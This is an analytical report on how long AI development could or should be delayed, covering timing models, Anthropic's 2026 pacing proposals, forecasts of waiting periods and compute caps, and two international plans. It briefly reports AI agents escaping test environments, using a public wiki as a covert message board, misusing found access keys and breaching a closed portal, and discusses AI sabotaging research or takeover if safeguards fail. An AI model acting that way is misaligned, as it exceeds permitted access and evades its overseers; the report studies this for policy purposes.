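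If people could also speed up the arrival of AGI, those facing an initial risk of 20 per cent would do best to get it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to pause before deploying it fully. He doesn't treat this as a policy prescription, since nobody controls the timing and a badly run pause could make things worse.

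These pauses are short largely because Bostrom assumes that the period of rapid progress is short. In the main table for this model, 32 of the 44 nonzero pauses end exactly when one of his assumed stages ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Nobody has data on how long such a period would last. It could be longer if AI assistants do good alignment research, or hardly happen at all if models keep getting harder to monitor.

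Tests make a fixed launch date less useful, because people can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. Bostrom models tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its risk, so a system with a 30 per cent risk fails 30 per cent of the time. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. The benefit depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

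### Whose future counts

Whether the best delay is months or decades depends largely on the background death rate assumed. Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent a year, the constant rate that would give people an average of 40 more years. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, and uses 0.75 per cent because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, but a constant rate of 2.5 per cent moves many of those deaths into the next few years. Bostrom's figure therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay, the kind he mostly discusses. In the illustration above, replacing it with Carlsmith's figure changes the best delay from nothing to about ten years. The best delay would really be somewhat shorter than that, because today's population will age while it waits, but it would still be several years.

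The best launch date differs even among people now alive. If research removes 10 per cent of the launch risk each year, then under the simple rule someone with ten years to live would accept a 50 per cent risk, while someone with sixty years left would wait until the risk fell to about 14 per cent. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or unhappy have less to lose and should also prefer an earlier launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay, at least if it considers only people who already exist.

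Future generations change the calculation far more, because extinction would prevent them from living, while an individual death would not. The relevant risk for them is a catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins civilization, which is much less likely in any given year than an individual's death. Carlsmith puts the risk from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent a year, rounding up the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6 per cent a century. An older model by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, used a survey from a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median participant expected a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spread evenly from 2015, the other 14 points amount to a little under 0.2 per cent a year. On those figures, getting AI a year sooner stops being worthwhile if the hurry raises the danger from AI from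 5 per cent to more than roughly 5.2, a relative increase of about 3 per cent.

Carlsmith concludes that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by 0.1 percentage points a year, judged by the survival of civilization, or by 1 point a year, judged by the lives of people now alive. He thinks research could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. In the illustration, where research removes a tenth of a 20 per cent risk, the risk falls by 2 points in the first year. His estimate is plausible if the initial risk is fairly high and research makes steady progress, but he has no measurements of how fast the risk is falling, so it remains a judgement.

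He also warns against demanding near-certainty of safety before a delay ends. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and research removes 10 per cent of the remaining launch risk each year, people should launch when the launch risk is about 1 per cent. Waiting for it to fall to 0.1 per cent would take another 22 years and expose people to a background risk of about 2.2 per cent, while reducing the launch risk by only 0.9 percentage points. Requiring a formal proof of safety before launch could therefore be too strict, even for someone who cares a great deal about future generations.

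*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people now alive, and one reader tested how much its answer depends on that. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 per cent and research cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of eight months and a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people gave up just a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they would still expect to live 1,008 years, but would wait 11 years before launching. The longer delay would reduce the risk from about 19 to 6 per cent.

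Ethicists have long disagreed about whether future people should count like this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, so there is no duty to create happy people. Elliott Thornley explains in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* why people are drawn to both sides. Future lives could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make present lives worth living, but if nobody creates those lives, no existing person is worse off.

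Several readers objected that Bostrom's restriction leaves out what living people want. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, pointed out that many people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, and studied it as one part of a more complicated ethics. He also noted that people love their parents as well as their children, and that concern for parents favours an earlier launch.

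It is reasonable for Bostrom to study one set of interests at a time, and anyone who wants a long halt should admit how it would harm the old and the sick. But the short delays he arrives at are poor guidance for a government, which has to consider its citizens' hopes for their descendants as well as their life expectancy.

### What the models leave out

Background risk can change during a delay. Carlsmith and Bostrom both point out that AI short of superintelligence could raise it by making biological weapons easier to produce. Effective treatments for ageing would lower it. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, with an 80 per cent launch risk, cutting the death rate to the level expected after superintelligence lengthens the best pause from 6 to 18 years. One reader complained that Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although it is the most obvious other way to save the same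 lives.

Economic growth may also change background risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can lower the total chance of catastrophe, because the world spends less time at each dangerous stage and richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. They consider faster progress across the whole economy, so their argument counts more strongly against a general slowdown than against one confined to the most advanced AI. Safe superintelligence also might not remove all the other dangers at once. Carlsmith expects that the years after it arrives could still be dangerous, in which case a delay adds less risk than the simple rule implies.

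A deeper problem is that in all these models, launch risk falls over time. This is reasonable for misalignment, because research accumulates. It is much less obviously true of power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Carlsmith notes that this danger could easily grow during a pause. Suppose that during a year's delay the risk of misalignment falls from 20 to 18 per cent, but the chance that a launch leads to permanent tyranny rises from 5 to 7 per cent. The delay has then gained nothing, because the second change cancels out the first.

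The models also leave out who holds power after a successful launch. Bostrom sets aside most questions about which countries and people would benefit, and his calculations assume that everyone gets the longer life. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. The average life expectancy of 8 billion people would then rise by less than five hours, and the greatest risk worth taking to raise it would fall from 97 per cent to about one in 80,000. Another reader thought that if the powerful aligned AI to themselves, many people could end up in inescapable servitude, which would be worse than the deaths the models count. More time for alignment research would not prevent this.

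## How much time company and national measures buy

Binder and Bostrom treat the launch date as something humanity can choose, but in practice a company can postpone only its own work, and a government can restrain only companies under its laws. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed some of its work, its chief executive proposed a law to slow every leading American developer, and forecasters estimated how much time these steps would gain.

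### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, in which agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei wanted every leading company to act as if the incident had been its own.

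*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists what else OpenAI's agents did that summer. They escaped from test environments, used a German software wiki as a message board, took census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a closed Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators, much as some banks have government supervisors working on their premises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said the steps could overlap, but the evaluators matter to all of them, because there is little reason to trust a promise to slow down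 if nobody can check it. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, outlined a law based on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test the models.
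3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The law would pace the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

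Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better ones. Amodei said this wait could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*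 (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Why six weeks gain three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its estimates the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so about 94 per cent of the delay would be lost. He thought the model slightly underestimated the postponement.

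It disappears because pretraining is only one source of progress. During the postponement, researchers still look for better methods with help from existing AI systems, and the later stages of training continue on older models. Whatever the researchers discover by January goes into the postponed run, which should produce a better model than the November run would have. The company loses only the research that needed the new model during those six weeks.

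Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the Project is right, the delay set Anthropic back only a few days in progress, although it may cost more in sales. In that case, the delay is a smaller sacrifice but also does less to slow AI. It is mainly useful for what Anthropic does before January, since a company should secure its weights before it has a model that would be dangerous if stolen.

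A waiting period gains more time because it affects every generation of models. The table gives the Project's median estimates for two milestones. Its estimates for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
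|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer grossly inadequate. He imagined that AI would need six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Stopping all research for 14 days at each generation would add 84 days. The estimates in the table are lower because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse.

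A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose that the pace of research is proportional to the capability, *C*, of the model that researchers are using, and that they must wait a time *L* before using a new one. Then

d*C*/d*t* = *k* × *C*(*t* − *L*),

and capability settles into growth at a rate *g*, where *g* = *k* × e^(−*gL*). If capability would double every six months without a wait, a two-month wait lengthens the doubling time to about 7.3 months. Two doublings then take 14.5 months instead of 12. A 14-day wait adds about 19 days. The delay keeps growing with each further doubling, which is why the later milestones in the table move more than the earlier ones.

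The Project's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he called generous. If companies could exempt minor upgrades, they would lose less time. Gould and Bostock used the Project's model, so their agreement with the Project is not independent confirmation.

The dates are much less certain. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the Project's model in which AI is slower to learn whether a result that scores well on a test has any real value. This one change delays the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. That is four times the most the Project expects to gain from a 90-day wait. But the gain from waiting may be less sensitive to such assumptions than the date is. In the calculation above, if capability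 doubled only once a year, a two-month wait would still add about two and a half months over two doublings.

### Waiting periods, compute caps and safety cases

Many people who want to pace AI have not settled on how to do it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that unless somebody works out the details now, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later. By December there were three main designs.

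A waiting period is the simplest measure to enforce. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a company send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. The company could then use that version only for safety tests until the period ended. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find. Training could continue in the meantime, because blocking it would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Improved methods would also pile up during the pause and could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumed.

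A compute cap limits the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the period of runaway progress by a year, far longer than any of the waiting periods above. (Larsen also co-wrote the 2022 argument for buying time.) Their example is a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. The cap would cut its capabilities research by more than three quarters, but the company could still sell access to its existing models and use the freed compute to serve more customers or do safety research.

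It is hard to decide which work counts as capabilities research, because an experiment on making models follow instructions may also make them more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. A company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks describing about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not classified as capabilities research. They concede that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. Under a 15 per cent cap, an error of six percentage points would still let a company do 40 per cent more capabilities research than the rule allows.

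In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a way around the classification problem. A company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results of that research. Auditors would not need to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used its safety compute to advance capabilities would be giving its discoveries to competitors. But it would also be giving them to China, so the rule works best for research that is safe to publish.

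Some separate evidence suggests that compute is a good thing to limit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. The model assumes that progress depends on compute for experiments, which rules out AI improving its own software ever faster without more chips. Amodei fears something close to that kind of self-improvement, so the result may overstate what a cap would achieve in the case that worries him most.

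In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged caps on research compute to be about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better. They would combine the two if politics allowed, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more lasting benefits. A long wait also prevents the newest models from being used to train their successors. Lifland and colleagues suggested a wait of about nine months, partly to delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or train the next model to share their goals.

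The remaining design is the closest to Amodei's fifth principle. A company would have to make a safety case, an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and stop development if outside auditors found it unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them for approval, and might end up certifying dangerous systems. Westover also thinks the rule would take effect too late, because thieves could steal a company's methods before it had a model to assess, and because it would be unsafe to wait until danger is imminent to find out how well development can be stopped.

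These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone in 2026. But a safety case, unlike the other designs, makes lifting a restriction depend on the danger. A 60-day wait ends after 60 days even if testers have learned nothing, and a 15 per cent cap includes no test for when 16 per cent would be safe. The Project accepts much of this. In August, Lifland and colleagues said their best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk enforced by independent assessors, though it would take longer to prepare. Their example was a limit of 1 per cent existential risk a month, which would still allow about 11 per cent over a year. The disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly about whether assessors are ready, and a government could impose a cap or a wait while they develop their methods.

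### Why companies need a law

A company that adopts one of these measures alone may fall behind its competitors. Companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

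The suit concerns agreements between companies, so it does not threaten a delay that one company decides on alone, like Anthropic's. A law that slows every company also avoids the problem, because no company has to make a deal with a competitor. OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments should make the rules rather than companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The next day, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause development.

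The federal government has gone some way towards Amodei's first step. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Amodei describes it, advocates industry-wide measures similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has begun to let in. Evaluators do not slow research by themselves, but they would make a later limit easier to enforce because they could see whether a company was obeying it.

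### Spending the lead over China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so the time it can safely gain depends partly on how far behind they are. Suppose that the leader is *L* months ahead, measured by how long its rival would need to catch up. If the leader continues at a fraction *f* of the rival's pace, the rival draws level after

*L*/(1 − *f*) months.

A six-month lead lasts six months if the leader stops completely, a year if it works at half the rival's pace, and 30 months at 80 per cent. In each case, the leader gains six months for safety work. At 80 per cent, for example, it takes 30 months to make the progress its rival would make in 24. A country can choose how quickly to use up its lead, but this does not add to the six months unless something slows the rival.

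Estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 are mostly under a year. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Westover says several months, and adds that the lead is larger than it looks because Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation) or steal methods. If American models improve more slowly, there is less to copy. Suppose half of China's progress came from copying. If the United States stopped advancing and China had already copied all it could, China would advance at half its former pace, and a six-month lead would last a year.

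Parrack argues that America's research lead of a few months matters less than its advantage in chips, which he puts at about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. It could therefore slow down, use much of its compute for safety and security, and still keep up with its rival. He adds that even without this advantage, a steadier pace might lose little time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

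Under the 15 per cent cap, an American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival would have roughly four-fifths as much compute for capabilities research, if the rival spent 64 per cent of its own compute on that research. The American laboratory would then progress slightly more slowly than the Chinese one, and its lead would gradually shrink. This assumes that the Chinese laboratory works alone. Parrack considers the possibility that China might pool its compute when American companies cannot, which would make the comparison less favourable to the American laboratory.

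Export controls help by limiting the chips a rival can buy. If they cut China's pace by a quarter, the United States could stop its research for eight months, rather than six, before losing a six-month lead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on export controls. But chip controls do not stop anyone from copying a model or stealing its weights. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and thinks the leading laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state without help. Better security may therefore gain more time than waiting a few more weeks, because it protects the lead that makes waiting possible.

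The controls also complicate Amodei's third step, in which China would cooperate on safety while the United States limits China's access to chips. Some cooperation is compatible with the controls, such as the hotline for reporting incidents that Amodei praised the White House for arranging with China. A shared limit on research would require much more of China, which might demand chips in return.

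### A year or two, or many years

Amodei expects an extra year or two to greatly reduce the danger, and he thinks the right choices could make the remaining risk very small. He rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland argues that an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. The deal might be a managed slowdown like the Project's Plan A. American companies would resume research only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

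The two positions depend on how fast research reduces the danger. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year would leave about 16 per cent after two years. Research that halves it each year would leave 5 per cent. To "greatly reduce" the risk, as Amodei puts it, research would therefore have to proceed at close to the faster rate, and even then the risk would take more than four years to fall below 1 per cent. The training results of 2026 show that researchers can make a lot of progress in a year on problems they can already observe in a model. The results give much less reason to expect the same rate for systems more capable than their makers. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice will be enough, and the complaint is fair on the central question of how much risk would remain.

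Even if a year or two is enough, Amodei's waiting period would not provide it, as Gould and Bostock point out. The Project estimates that a 90-day wait would provide at most about five months. Amodei could reply that an agency could lengthen the wait, and that blocking unsafe models might delay them for much longer. But both depend on regulators' discretion, so nobody can count on a particular number of months. Of the measures here, only the 15 per cent cap is estimated to provide a full year, and Larsen and Dean expect even that to be too short unless governments use it to establish something more durable.

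The Project's own plan has a similar weakness, because a complete pause uses up the lead as fast as possible. If the lead is several months and China keeps working, American negotiators have that long to get a deal, or at least a Chinese slowdown, before they must choose between resuming and falling behind. On the other hand, Westover argues that a company that slows down now is more believable than one that promises to stop later, and the same could be true of a country.

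## Two international plans: a long halt and a managed slowdown

If American officials used their lead to seek a deal, they would need terms to propose, and researchers have drafted two detailed sets. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop AI from advancing until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, is a year-by-year scenario that starts in July 2026. In it, the United States and China let AI keep advancing below a shared limit, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. American leaders in the scenario make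 only good decisions, but everyone else, including the Chinese government, follows their own interests.

### What each plan would restrict

Under the draft treaty, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much for its V3 model, which was near the frontier in August 2025. A developer training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller training runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit, but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

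Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, to a monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 of these chips perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Breaking the training limit with a cluster that small would be very slow.

A limit on compute would not work for long by itself, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a model needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would not have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven,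 as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue freely.

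Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they mention two precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, and at the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed not to run certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Neither involved stopping the main research of some of the world's most valuable companies.

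Plan A would leave those companies in business. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Companies would train their models in data centres that both governments could inspect, below a capability ceiling that the two countries would raise together. The countries would raise the ceiling quickly from the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade, when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts.

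Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan noted that most of this progress would come from more chips, while governments held back better methods. This makes cheating harder, because a secret project can copy a method but has to find its own chips. The halt would also let factories keep making chips, but people could use them only to run existing models and train small ones.

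The public would give up much less under Plan A. In the scenario, each American receives a yearly dividend from the AI economy, which rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These figures are highly speculative, but even a small fraction of such growth would make it much easier to persuade voters to accept a slowdown than a halt.

### What the time is for

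Scher and colleagues want to give human researchers time to solve alignment. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But since nobody knows how hard the problem is, they would plan for a halt lasting decades and let leaders shorten it later. They expect governments to need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and power concentration even if alignment turns out to be easy.

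They would not rely on AI to do the research, because early systems may not be capable enough to solve alignment quickly and more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. In Plan A, by contrast, billions of expert-level systems would work on the problem from the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten estimates they would contribute tens of billions of researcher-years, compared with the 300 or so people who worked on alignment in 2022. Because these systems might be misaligned, they would work under heavy guard, which Alexander thinks could contain systems at this level but not a superintelligence.

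The choice between the plans therefore depends largely on whether people can get honest, competent alignment research out of an AI they do not fully trust. If they can, a halt gives up by far the largest research workforce available. Otherwise, developers under Plan A would spend years building systems that could take over if the safeguards fail, and would get little useful research in return.

The halt also has to start early. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments must also control what people do with the models they already have. This would be more intrusive and harder to check. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up research that much. Now that AI systems help build their successors, a treaty would probably need further rules that the 2025 draft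 leaves out.

Scher and colleagues argue that every delay makes the treaty harder to enforce, yet their plan has six stages and the treaty takes effect only in the fourth. In the first stage, the United States and China issue a joint declaration promising, among other things, not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The two countries then set up secure channels, exchange yearly reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third stage they negotiate limits and test ways to check them. The last two stages, after the treaty takes effect, are for solving the problems of superintelligence and then building it safely. Arms control has often developed in steps like these, but they take time. Scher and colleagues give no dates and call the sequence hypothetical.

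### How each plan ends

The draft treaty has no expiry date. The proposal suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they take on and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. It also suggests pairing this with strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the technology. All of this is open to negotiation.

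The United States and China would make the decision through an Executive Council, which other powerful countries might later join. Every member would have a veto, so either government could block stricter limits or keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to proceed. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

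Other countries would have little say but strong reasons to join, since only members could own large clusters or buy AI chips. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb the project. Scher and colleagues insist on worldwide enforcement because they think a deal between the United States and China alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

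If all goes well, the world eventually builds superintelligence and keeps the institutions that made this possible. The draft includes very little about who would control that superintelligence. The plan is meant to buy time, but one veto could turn it into a permanent ban.

Plan A has a more definite ending. Around 2040, once people are very certain their AI systems are fully aligned, governments give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons and similar matters. Astral Codex Ten calls this the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders would still run day-to-day policy, but if one of them attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch, the AI would refuse.

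The Project reasons that people break treaties, run secret projects and start nuclear wars, so a trustworthy AI that controlled the weapons could prevent all three. The treaty between the United States and China is therefore designed to last only until AI can take over its job. After that, nobody needs to hurry. Superintelligence follows soon after the handover in the scenario, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. If the trusted systems thought that making superintelligence safe would take until 2100, people should wait until then.

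Plan A includes elaborate inspections and a jointly managed ceiling, but it is closer than the halt to the pure time-buying view because it relies on human institutions for about a decade and on aligned AI afterwards. The plan depends on the judgement, around 2040, that the systems are safe to trust. If that judgement were wrong, people would have trouble correcting the mistake, since the AI would control the weapons they might need. The handover would also reverse one of the few existing agreements between the two countries, a 2024 understanding that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues want to build on that understanding.

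The plan's authors give it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced a podcast about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the Project, sees about a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead.

### The case for going slower

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. It chose 2040 because a deal probably could not last much longer, since treaties lapse and cheating may become easier. Alexander adds that a longer wait also carries a background risk of wars and pandemics, though he thinks that if this were the only concern, a slightly longer wait would be justified.

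Some critics want a halt of at least 25 years. The AI Futures Project included such a plan, Plan S, as an alternative to Plan A, and one of the authors wrote in the discussion of the announcement that Plan S might even be better. A participant who favoured Plan S wanted to spend the time on human enhancement. Another replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points, would be almost impossible within 30 years and unlikely even in 60. If that is right, a halt for this purpose would have to last two generations or more.

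Someone else preferred the reverse of Plan A, which would let researchers improve their algorithms but tightly restrict the supply of chips. They guessed that this could buy 15 to 30 years by itself. It would leave less hardware for a sudden race if the deal collapsed, but it would also help anyone who found a way to train dangerous models on a few hidden chips.

The longest argument was about publishing. One critic expected researchers to eventually discover a learning method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres nearly useless. The critic wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to people with a security clearance, make spreading it a serious crime, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. In Plan A, governments also try to slow the search for better methods, but new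 ideas have to be public.

A defender of the plan answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether a company's safety case is sound. Another participant pointed out that under the critic's rules both governments would learn of any breakthrough, and each could then run a superintelligence without the other knowing. The critic conceded that extinction would still probably follow within three years. The delay was meant to leave time for a miracle, and the critic's best guess at one was the arrival of friendly aliens.

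Secrecy therefore helps against small groups but makes the deal between governments less stable. Scher and colleagues would partly avoid this problem by banning the research itself, so that there is no breakthrough to hide. For this to work, inspectors would have to find a handful of people with good ideas and ordinary computers, which is much harder than finding a data centre.

### Whether states would agree

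Carlsmith argues that the risk of extinction can stop the AI race from being a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Many people think a deal is hopeless because they see the race this way. In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence alone faces a 50 per cent risk of extinction and otherwise gets the world order it wants. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60 per cent, and any survivors live in the rival's world. If neither rushes, the risk is 10 per cent, and the outcome is somewhere between what the two countries want.

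Count extinction as 0, winning outright as 1 and the shared outcome as *v*. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 and holding back is worth 0.9 × *v*. Restraint is better when

0.9 × *v* > 0.5,

that is, when the shared outcome is worth more than about 0.56 of winning. If the rival rushes, though, the best reply is still to rush, because coming first brings both a lower risk and a better result. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Restraint and racing are both stable, and each country wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

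A country can have good reason to hold back without fully trusting its rival. Suppose the shared outcome is worth 0.75, life in the rival's world is worth 0.5, and each side is equally likely to win a race. Holding back is then worth 0.675 if the rival also holds back and 0.2 if it rushes. Rushing is worth 0.5 if the rival holds back and 0.35 if it also rushes. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the country thinks its rival is at least 46 per cent likely to do the same.

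All this assumes that governments believe the danger is real. A government that thought rushing alone carried a 20 per cent risk would hold back only if the shared outcome were worth at least 0.89 times as much as winning. If it put the risk at 10 per cent, it would see no added danger in rushing, and would hold back only if sharing were as good as winning. Carlsmith acknowledges that a country with beliefs like these might race whatever its rival did, and might not even want a deal.

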